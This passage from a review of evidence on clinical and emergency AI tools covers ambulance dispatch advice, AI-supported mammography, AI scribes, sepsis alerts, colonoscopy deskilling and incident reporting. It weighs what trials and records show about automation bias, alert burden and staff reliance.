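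The trial covered moments when one ambulance became free and two or more low-priority patients were waiting for it. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button, and the software randomly either marked the patient with the highest risk according to a model or stored the model's choice without showing it. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS score, calculated from vital signs measured later.

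Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the mark and 62.5% of 585 without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The gain is modest and statistically fragile. The team stopped before reaching its planned 1,500 situations and reports that a different random seed for filling in missing vital signs could change whether the result was significant.

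The effect on behaviour was much clearer. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the model suggested in 80.9% of situations when they could see the suggestion, against 54.0% when they could not. When randomisation hid the suggestion, some apparently pressed the button again to try to see it, which might explain why the groups were unequal in size. Unlike Copenhagen's dispatchers, the Swedish ones had asked for the advice. It concerned a decision they already faced, in which unaided judgement did little better than chance, and following it required no extra ambulance.

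The mark was red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. Dispatchers barely adjusted their trust to the colour. They followed the model's choice 81.7% of the time when the mark was red and 80.3% when it was orange, although the choice was right in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in compliance over nearly four years. However, the estimated odds of following the model fell by 2% a month (P = .07), a rate that would halve them in about three years. The data therefore do not rule out a slow loss of trust.

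### Mammography with fewer readings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI as a way to save work in a screening programme that normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists saw the scores. If a mammogram scored 8 or more, they first looked at it unmarked and could then see the software's marks on suspicious areas.

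Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists made 61,248 readings for 53,043 women screened with AI and 109,692 for 52,872 women screened without it, a reduction of 44.2%. The radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and the false-positive rate hardly differed.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

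Readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2 because the trial's rule for assigning readers gave most mammograms only one. This does not show whether each reading became quicker or easier. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues did not measure reading time in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women. Assuming 50 mammograms an hour, they estimated that the AI group needed 4.6 months less of one radiologist's work.

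Radiologists may also find it harder to stay attentive during the remaining work. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, screening found six cancers, or one in about 5,000. Bainbridge expected people to do this kind of monitoring badly. Lång and colleagues had worried that reading alone would make radiologists anxious and lead them to refer more cases to consensus meetings, where two radiologists decide together, but the proportion of cases referred did not change.

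Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping to exploit automation bias. They expected radiologists to dismiss harmless findings more readily in low-risk mammograms and look more suspiciously at high-risk ones. False positives did not rise, so they inferred that no harmful bias had appeared. But false positives are evidence about commission errors, whereas a radiologist reassured by a low score would overlook a cancer. The later figures on interval cancers test that better. Interval cancers did not rise either, although extra misses at low scores could have been offset if the AI helped radiologists find more cancers at high ones.

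The radiologists also did not simply follow the AI. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The analysis was too early to show how many of the other 301 had a cancer that the radiologists had wrongly dismissed.

### AI note-taking

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated primary care consultations. Time savings in live clinics have been much smaller.

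*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. Each physician was randomly assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Compared with usual practice, time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% fall with DAX was not statistically significant. According to HealthDay, Nabla users saved 41 seconds and physicians without a scribe saved 18, a net gain of 23 seconds.

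The effect was small partly because physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, its average saving of 9.5% would mean a saving of about 32% in the visits where physicians used it. That is still less than half the saving in the simulation, and physicians probably chose the visits that suited the tool.

Perceived workload improved more than time did. On a task load scale from 0 to 400, DAX users' scores fell by 39.9 points relative to the comparison group and Nabla users' by 31.7, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX users reported a lighter workload even though the tool did not clearly save them time. Physicians may find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write while listening. However, they knew which group they were in, and people given a new tool meant to lighten their work may rate that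 work more favourably.

A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin had a similar pattern of results. Researchers randomised 66 practitioners to start using an AI scribe in three waves of 22 (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). Consultant360 reports that exhaustion and disengagement fell, that professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, and that average note-quality scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the software company provided no funding.

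Neither trial gives a rate of errors per note. In the larger one, physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which correspond to "occasionally". The physicians also reported one mild adverse event. But they can only report errors they notice, and the dangerous errors are the ones they miss and sign. To count those, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits.

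Evidence on how other kinds of AI affect workload is thinner. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review and meta-analysis, describes the certainty of the evidence as very low for imaging software and decision support. It also reports that workload rose unexpectedly in one study of software that marks findings in images and one of sepsis alerts. Unlike scribes, which take over a task clinicians already had, marks and alerts give them more to check.

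### A chatbot that questions patients first

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked directly for signs of copying. At two hospitals in western China, a language model called PreA questioned patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist. It then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or not use it at all.

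Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Participating doctors saw 28.5 patients a shift, against 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial, so the shorter consultations did not necessarily reduce doctors' workload. That comparison was not randomised, and busier or faster doctors may have been more likely to take part.

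To check for copying, the researchers trained a program to sort 876 clinical notes by whether the doctor had seen a PreA report. It did no better than chance (P = .81). The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly between the two groups either. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's assessments.

The trial is good evidence against wholesale copying, but its design made such copying difficult. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into their notes. A program that compares whole sets of notes would also probably miss a wrong suggestion that swayed one doctor in 50.

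Comparing each report with the doctor's own note does not show whether the report influenced the doctor. Experts judged that the two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in a few per cent, and the doctor's entry was blank in most of the rest. When doctors did write something, it matched the report more than nine times in ten. This may be because the chatbot was right, because doctors followed it, or because the experts defined agreement generously, counting notes that matched one of several possible diagnoses. Patients in the comparison group never used PreA, so there were no reports hidden from doctors to show how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

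### Why live trials look milder

None of these trials found the steep losses that appeared when researchers planted errors, partly because the trials report averages over all cases. Suppose that a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and that clinicians who follow it lose 40 percentage points of accuracy on them. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.8 points. A trial would need about 40,000 cases in each group to detect a fall of that size from 80%, and a small benefit in the other 98% of cases could hide it.

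The Swedish dispatch trial allows a rough estimate of what happened when the advice was wrong, because the researchers stored the model's hidden choices. Suppose that each situation involved two patients (the average was 2.2). A dispatcher was then correct either by following a right suggestion or by rejecting a wrong one. Spangler and colleagues calculated that full compliance would have been correct in 72.2% of situations, so the model was wrong in 27.8%. If *A* is the dispatchers' accuracy and *F* the share of situations in which they chose the model's patient, the share in which they chose that patient and were right is

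(*A* + *F* − 27.8%) / 2

The figure was 60.7% when the suggestion was visible and 44.4% when it was hidden. When the model was right, dispatchers chose correctly 84% of the time with the suggestion and 61% of the time without it. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly 27% of the time with the suggestion and 65% of the time without it.

Wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by about 38 percentage points, no smaller a loss than the 32 points of sensitivity that the Nottingham mammogram readers lost on cancers their software had missed. Right suggestions raised it by 23 points and were much more common, so average accuracy still improved. The estimate assumes that the model was equally accurate in both groups. It also leaves out tied NEWS scores, which the researchers counted as correct whichever patient went first. Allowing for ties reduces the loss to about 30 points.

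Other differences probably do make practice safer than the laboratory. Swedish dispatchers conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, and two radiologists still read the riskiest mammograms. Researchers also choose tools and patients with safety in mind. Spangler and colleagues included only low-priority patients for that reason, so their result may not apply to patients in immediate danger. And where dispatchers disregarded a model, as in Copenhagen, neither its mistakes nor its correct alerts could have much effect.

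Longer use could also have the opposite effect. Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe in screening, radiologists may come to rely on it too much, and harmful automation bias may grow. The larger scribe trial lasted two months, and PreA enrolled patients for less than three. Trials this short may have ended before staff learned to trust the tools, in which case they could not measure how staff behave once they do.

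## Records of systems in everyday use

Hospital software stores the scores it calculates, the alerts it shows and often the time of each response. These records cover every patient and go back years, so researchers can follow a tool long after a trial would have ended. But nobody assigned the patients or staff at random, so a difference between two groups may have causes other than the tool. Researchers also usually have to infer the right answer from what staff did at the time.

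### The first Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record software is used by more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model triggered an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%.

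University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a flagged patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would still have evaluated eight patients to find one case. The benefit was smaller still, because doctors had already started treating many of the patients the model caught. Only 183 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so they might have benefited from the alert.

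Epic's own tests had given an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, against 0.63 at Michigan. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap arose largely from how Epic defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that clinicians miss some cases, and that a model built this way learns to predict the ones they catch, at the time they catch them. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its scores partly reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

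A later evaluation at Michigan tested this by discarding the scores that came after staff had begun to act. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports results of 87% with all scores included, 63% with only those from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. An alert that mostly follows the doctor's suspicion interrupts staff about a patient whom colleagues are already treating. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

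### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old.

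The new model is clearly better, but its performance varied widely between the four systems:

| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value | Median warning before staff suspected sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours | 15.4% |
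| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours | 20.0% |

A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could receive far too many alerts or far too few. Michigan staff would receive few alerts at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory staff would receive a great many at Michigan's threshold of 14. Even if each hospital set its own threshold to catch 60% of cases, the model would flag about 19% of patients at Michigan and 5% at MetroHealth. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the performance of several Epic prediction tools also varied a good deal between studies, and that the tools scored lower in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

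The last column of the table matters because the model is unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. Michigan's 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 70% of cases, so the model would catch about 42% of all cases there. At Emory it would catch about 54%.

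Hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### How many false alerts staff receive

The number of alerts for each true one depends on how soon sepsis must follow for an alert to count as true. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 4 to 8 alerts for each one followed by sepsis at some point in the hospital stay. The number rises to 21 to 35 if only sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours counts, and to 24 to 69 if the limit is four hours. The longer period suits a decision to put a patient on a watch list, but a doctor who leaves another patient to respond to an alert needs to know about the next few hours.

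Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting by hospital stay with counting by prediction, using 31,951 stays in the Boston area. Counting each stay once gave 6 false alerts for every true one. Counting each prediction separately gave 24, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting by stay favours the model in two ways. For patients who develop sepsis, researchers take the highest score in the eight hours before it starts and ignore earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also go home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them.

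Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a patient for several hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. In their simulation, muting reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. This is dangerous if staff dismiss the first alert and forget it, but less so if that alert leads them to keep watching the patient. A simulation based only on scores cannot include how staff respond. The Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, so their results probably understate what it can do.

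The timing of alerts adds to the problem. In Boston, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. Most early alerts therefore come while a nurse and a doctor are assessing the new arrival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was also most accurate in emergency departments. At nine hospitals in Massachusetts, its AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Ward nurses, who see each patient only at intervals, probably need warnings more than emergency staff do, but the warnings they get are less accurate.

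### What counts as sepsis

Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits. The definition US hospitals use for quality reporting produced 2,366 cases, and the model's AUC on it was 0.94. The definition most common in research produced 5,832 cases, and the AUC was 0.89. On a third definition, designed for public health surveillance, the AUC was 0.85. Hospitals therefore need to check which definition was used before they compare published figures.

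The research definition has a more serious limitation because it requires that a doctor suspected an infection, which researchers infer from an order for cultures and a course of antibiotics. A patient whom nobody treated does not count as a sepsis case. If the model and the staff both missed someone with sepsis, the records contain no omission error, even though a better alert would have helped that patient most.

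An alert can also inflate its own measured accuracy. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, the patient has met half of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their results, since the model was already in use when they collected their data. They note that the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version replaced the old. The studies in Boston and across Massachusetts are more reassuring because the model ran silently in both, so its scores could not influence staff. Its AUC by stay in those studies (0.86 and 0.89) was within the range that Wong and colleagues found, so any inflation is probably small.

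### Prompt responses and lower mortality

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. In 2022 the researchers reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies a death rate of roughly 14% instead of 18%.

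The researchers were right to study only patients whose alert came before treatment, but prompt responses were not assigned at random. A ward with enough nurses will answer alerts quickly, and it will also give fluids on time and notice a falling blood pressure. A patient with a fever and an obvious chest infection is easier to diagnose and treat than one with vague symptoms and four other diseases, who is more likely to die whatever the software does. Adjustment can remove such differences only to the extent that they were recorded. Staff also tend to go first to the patients who look worst, which may bias the results in the other direction and hide some of the benefit.

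The comparison also covers only patients with alerts. It tests whether a quick response helps, but it cannot show how the same patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS, where a nurse might have noticed many of them just as soon. Researchers could test this by randomly showing some alerts and hiding others, as the Copenhagen ambulance service did.

TREWS appears to burden staff less than the Epic model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a companion paper, reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits, or about one for every 15. Staff recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

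These figures are not directly comparable with Epic's. The people who confirmed the cases had just read an alert that the patient might have sepsis, so automation bias could have raised the 38%. At the hospital in the companion paper, TREWS also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which makes alerts more reliable but later. The researchers could not say whether TREWS did better than the hospital's previous system, because they had no records of that system's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

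### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Records can also show whether people lose skill, which takes longer than most trials last. The most-discussed evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors there performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without.

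The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

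If the tool caused the fall, about one patient in 17 left an unaided colonoscopy with adenomas that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade predicts such a loss, but three months is surprisingly fast for doctors with that much practice. A change of habit is a more likely cause. Doctors used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less actively when there is none, just as the Nottingham readers missed cancers that their software had not marked. Doctors could correct a habit much faster than they could regain a lost skill.

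The study had no comparison centres that never received the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. The workload rose 74%, from 795 colonoscopies before the tool arrived to 1,382 after, 734 of them with AI. Busier doctors may withdraw the instrument faster and see less. The patients may have changed too, because the periods fell in different seasons of the covid pandemic.

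The strongest reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the AI-assisted colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Trials of these tools have generally found that they raise detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the tool could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection in all patients, such as the heavier workload or a healthier group of patients. A study that followed similar centres without AI over the same months could distinguish between these explanations. Until such a study is done, the result is a good reason to monitor unaided detection wherever hospitals introduce these tools, but weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

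### Reports to the US regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report problems to it, and clinicians may also do so. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 on devices that use machine learning. They classified 93% as problems with the device and 7% as problems with how people used it. The data that went into the device contributed to the problem in 82% of reports, more than any other factor.

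Use problems were rare, but they were about four times as likely as device problems to harm a patient (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Since 16% of all the reports described actual harm, roughly half of the 19 or so use problems must have harmed someone, compared with about one in eight device problems.

The 7% is a poor measure of how often people misuse these devices. When a machine freezes, the fault is obvious and someone will probably report it. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer because the software did not mark it may never learn of the mistake, or may see it as their own error rather than the software's. If a hospital had 100 device faults and 100 cases in which staff followed wrong advice, and staff reported 50 of the faults and 4 of the other cases, only 7% of the 54 reports would concern use, although use caused half of the events.

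Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices in the same database. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%), but another 148 reports (34%) did not contain enough information to tell.

### One incident under five frameworks

The division between device problems and use problems also depends on the classification the analyst uses. Jabin's *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* classifies a single incident under five frameworks. On 18 January 2026, the system that displays and stores all patients' heart monitoring in an intensive care unit lost its connection to the server at about 11 a.m. and again at about 1 p.m. No alarm sounded, and staff discovered the gap only at 4 p.m., when they tried to look at past readings. A specially trained colleague followed the restart instructions, but the screen froze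 and the IT department had to restart the main computer. Nobody found that a patient had been harmed, but the missing data made it impossible to be sure.

The system was not AI, but the same thing could happen to any early-warning system that depends on a server. It is also the problem Bainbridge described, in which staff rely on an alarm and nothing tells them when it stops working. The five frameworks describe the event, and in particular the five hours before anyone noticed, in different ways:

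| Framework | Main description of the incident | Where it places the delay |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization's patient safety classification | Missing information, with a risk of severe harm | Late detection, with a lack of automatic alerts as a contributing factor |
| Health IT classification | Technical fault: a lost connection, then a failed restart | Human use of information |
| SEIPS 2.0, a model of clinical work | Disruption of a whole work system | The process for detecting incidents |
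| Sittig and Singh's sociotechnical model | Several weaknesses that combined, including the lack of a backup | No monitoring of the system's own condition |
| HFACS-Healthcare, a classification of human error | Organisational decisions, with no unsafe act by staff | Staff's reduced situation awareness and poor oversight of the system |

A manager who read only the second row would repair the connection and perhaps remind staff to check their screens, while one who read only the fourth would buy a backup and an alarm for lost connections. Someone who counted incidents by where each scheme places the delay would record a human factor under the health IT classification and a missing technical safeguard under Sittig and Singh's model.

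Jabin emphasises that the analyses under all five frameworks attribute the event to the system and none blames the staff. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jabin applied all five frameworks alone and to the same short report, which already named the lost connection and the missing alerts as causes. Several analysts working separately, each with one framework and access to the staff involved, might have disagreed more. The choice of framework probably matters most when a person did make a mistake. For example, if a nurse had dismissed a true alert after nine false ones, an analyst looking for unsafe acts would find the dismissal at once, while an analyst looking at the whole work system would find the nine false alerts.

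### Under-reporting and expert rankings

Under-reporting affects all incident data, whether or not AI is involved. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites figures from the US government's Office of Inspector General that about half of patient safety events go unreported. ECRI, a non-profit organisation that studies patient safety, blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff fear the consequences of speaking up. Mistakes with AI are harder still to report, because staff must first recognise that the software influenced them. Researchers have also paid little attention to what happens after such a mistake. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, reviewed 28 reports and found none that evaluated who was accountable for an AI error or how a patient could obtain redress.

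In January, ECRI ranked over-reliance on chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The top concern on its later list of patient safety concerns for 2026 is AI in diagnosis, which ECRI thinks could lead to missed, delayed and wrong diagnoses.

These rankings are expert judgements of danger, though journalists sometimes report them as measurements. AI in diagnosis ranks first, but this does not show that it has already caused more harm than anything else on the list. No database could show that it harms more patients than the second item, reduced access to rural health care, or the fourth, federal funding cuts. The fifth is the failure to recognise and report harm, so ECRI itself considers the incident data incomplete. Expert judgement is a sensible way to choose priorities when the data are poor, and experts may notice a new danger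 years before it appears in the records.

### Records from crises

Crisis management has few comparable records. In SAPEA's review, the fullest account of AI in a real disaster response is of the 2015 Nepal earthquake. Rescue Global, a relief organisation, used tools from the ORCHID research project. Volunteers and machine learning sorted unverified reports from the public and placed them on a map. A shared display combined these reports with satellite images and social media, so several teams could see the same information. Software also drafted response plans when time was short, then checked whether their assumptions still held.

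SAPEA states that the system "helped save a number of lives" and calls the deployment strong validation for the idea of people and AI agents working as a collective. Rescue Global's staff said that the system helped them deliver aid faster. SAPEA does not say how many lives were saved or how anyone established this. It does not report how many messages the software put in the wrong category or place, how much faster aid arrived, or how often staff changed the drafted plans. There was no similar area where teams worked without the system. Nick Jennings, one of the ten or so people who worked on the review, originated the idea that SAPEA says the deployment validates.

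The account does show that experienced responders were willing to use such tools in a disaster and that the tools ran on laptops with little infrastructure. It also reports that staff had to adapt how they worked to the AI and needed time to trust it. Rescue Global used the drafted plans when time was shortest. This may have carried a risk that nobody examined, because the participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study relied too much on AI under time pressure.

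SAPEA's review of the covid pandemic reports that Bluetooth contact-tracing apps often warned people who had not been at risk, and many of them stopped using the apps, a form of alert fatigue among the public. It also describes apps that enforced quarantine by demanding selfies and location data, but crashed or gave people too little time to respond, 15 minutes in Ukraine. These apps then wrongly reported people for breaking quarantine, and officials had to check in person, which used up the labour the apps were meant to save.

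Researchers built hundreds of models to diagnose covid or predict its course, many of them from chest scans. Reviewers judged the vast majority to have a high risk of bias. Some developers had taken their positive cases from one place and their negative cases from another, so a model could score well by recognising where a scan came from. Hospitals adopted such tools when they were short of staff and had brought in clinicians with little relevant experience, who were less able to challenge a wrong suggestion.

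Warning software without AI has failed in similar ways since then. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, the county sent an evacuation warning intended for people near one fire to almost 10 million residents. An investigation by the office of Congressman Robert Garcia found that staff had marked the correct area but the software had not saved it, probably because of a network disruption. Nothing stopped the message from going out to the whole county. An AI system that drafts or targets warnings would depend on the same network and final check.

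Such cases become known because millions of people receive the message. If a planner sends rescue teams to the wrong district because a damage map left out the right one, the error may never be discovered. SAPEA proposes a European platform on which crisis authorities would share what worked and what failed, along with common protocols for evaluating their tools. It also points out that nobody does some tasks, such as processing satellite images, without AI anymore, so researchers have nothing to compare it with.

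## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys

A hospital's records may show that a nurse acknowledged an alert after 40 minutes, but not that she had already examined the patient or had spent half an hour trying to reach a doctor by phone. Safety researchers distinguish work as documented, in procedures and records, from work as done. The two differ because people constantly adapt to interruptions, faulty equipment and each other, and hardly anyone writes these adaptations down.

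Watching people work reveals habits so familiar that they would not think to mention them. Asking staff is the best way to learn why they ignored a tool, or what they fear will happen if they follow it. Neither method reliably shows how common these behaviors and fears are, because the groups are small and most participants are volunteers.

### A two-person dispatch desk in Wales

Nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day reach the Welsh Ambulance Service's control centre in Cwmbran. At one desk, a critical care clinician and an allocator search these calls for patients who could benefit from an intensive care team at the scene. They send teams to about 15 incidents a day, while the ordinary ambulance service deals with every call. The pair cover all of Wales in 12-hour shifts and coordinate the teams they send.

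Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied the desk to find out whether AI could help there, and with what. A researcher spent more than 50 hours learning the work and five more developing a way to classify the staff's conversations, then recorded them for another 17 hours. On average over four shifts, there were 30.6 exchanges an hour, or about one every two minutes:

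| Kind of exchange | Per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two staff, about the overall situation | 13.6 | 44% |
| With crews, hospitals and others outside the desk | 8.4 | 27% |
| Between the two staff, about a particular call | 3.4 | 11% |
| Other brief exchanges between the two, mostly yes or no | 3.0 | 10% |
| Organisational news and housekeeping | 1.2 | 4% |
| Advice that one gave the other from experience | 1.1 | 4% |

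About 73% of exchanges were between the two people at the desk, although conversations with outsiders took up more of their time. An update on the overall situation might be that a helicopter crew will soon be free or that two calls need the same team.

The staff gave each other 10.3 of these updates an hour and asked for only 3.3. If each request got one answer, about seven of the 10.3 were unprompted. Unprompted updates would then be the most common kind of exchange, as Wilson and colleagues emphasise, but less than a quarter of the total. The pattern also depended on who was working. In two shifts with the same experienced allocator, unprompted updates made up 20 of 24 exchanges about the situation in the busiest hour of one shift, but only 4 of 29 in the busiest hour of the other.

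To offer useful information unasked, a person has to know what their colleague is working on and will need next. When colleagues sat together, they pointed at screens, used hand signals and followed each other's telephone calls by overhearing one side. When they worked from different places, they often muted their shared line during outside calls and then had to report what they had heard. The night shifts, when staff worked remotely, had about 22 exchanges an hour, compared with 39 on the day shifts. Distance may not be the reason for the difference, because at night fewer calls come in and only one of the four aircraft can fly.

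### Where a tool could help the desk

Wilson and colleagues divide the work into three decisions. Staff first choose which calls to open from a list that shows one line of text per call. They then decide whether to seek more information, usually by listening to the call or contacting someone at the scene. Finally, the clinician decides whether to send a team. Staff open more than half of all calls, seek information from the scene on fewer than 2%, and send a team to fewer than 1%.

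A tool that recommended whether to send a team would need data on which crews are nearly free, which hospital is full and which team has faulty equipment. The staff keep most of this in their heads or on paper, so somebody would have to type it in whenever it changed. Clinicians also doubted that software could question a caller as they do. If they hear a baby crying during a call about a choking child, they ask whether that is the patient, because a child who can cry is getting some air. A colleague can justify a judgement in a few words when asked, but clinicians expected software to give long explanations, or even to scroll their screens to show its evidence.

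The study did not test an AI tool, so the damage from a badly placed one is inferred. The inference is plausible because staff who are reading explanations or entering data have less attention for each other. If they stopped offering unprompted updates, no record would show the loss, and each might make reasonable decisions based on an outdated idea of where the teams were.

The ambulance service had already tried to help the desk by letting its call-takers flag calls that might need critical care, but the call-takers found these calls hard to recognise. They flagged many that did not need critical care and missed many that did. The flags gave the desk one more thing to check, and the service eventually removed them.

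Wilson and colleagues favour using software to help staff choose which calls to open. At busy times the list may contain 250 calls, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. When both staff are busy with other tasks, the list may go unchecked for more than half an hour. A simple score beside each call would help them catch up. The software would need only the text already in the list, and checking a false alarm would take a mouse click and a quick look. Staff could also correct a sample of scores each shift, which would take far longer for the later decisions. The clinicians strongly preferred help at this early stage.

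One line of text contains little information, and the code in it can mislead. For example, a call-taker may code a person lying under a heavy object as a simple fall. A model would also have no reliable set of right answers to learn from. If a patient dies before the team can treat them, the records show no critical care treatment, although sending the team may have been right. Patients who needed a team and did not get one are hard to find. A model would therefore have to learn mainly from the judgement of the staff it is supposed to help.

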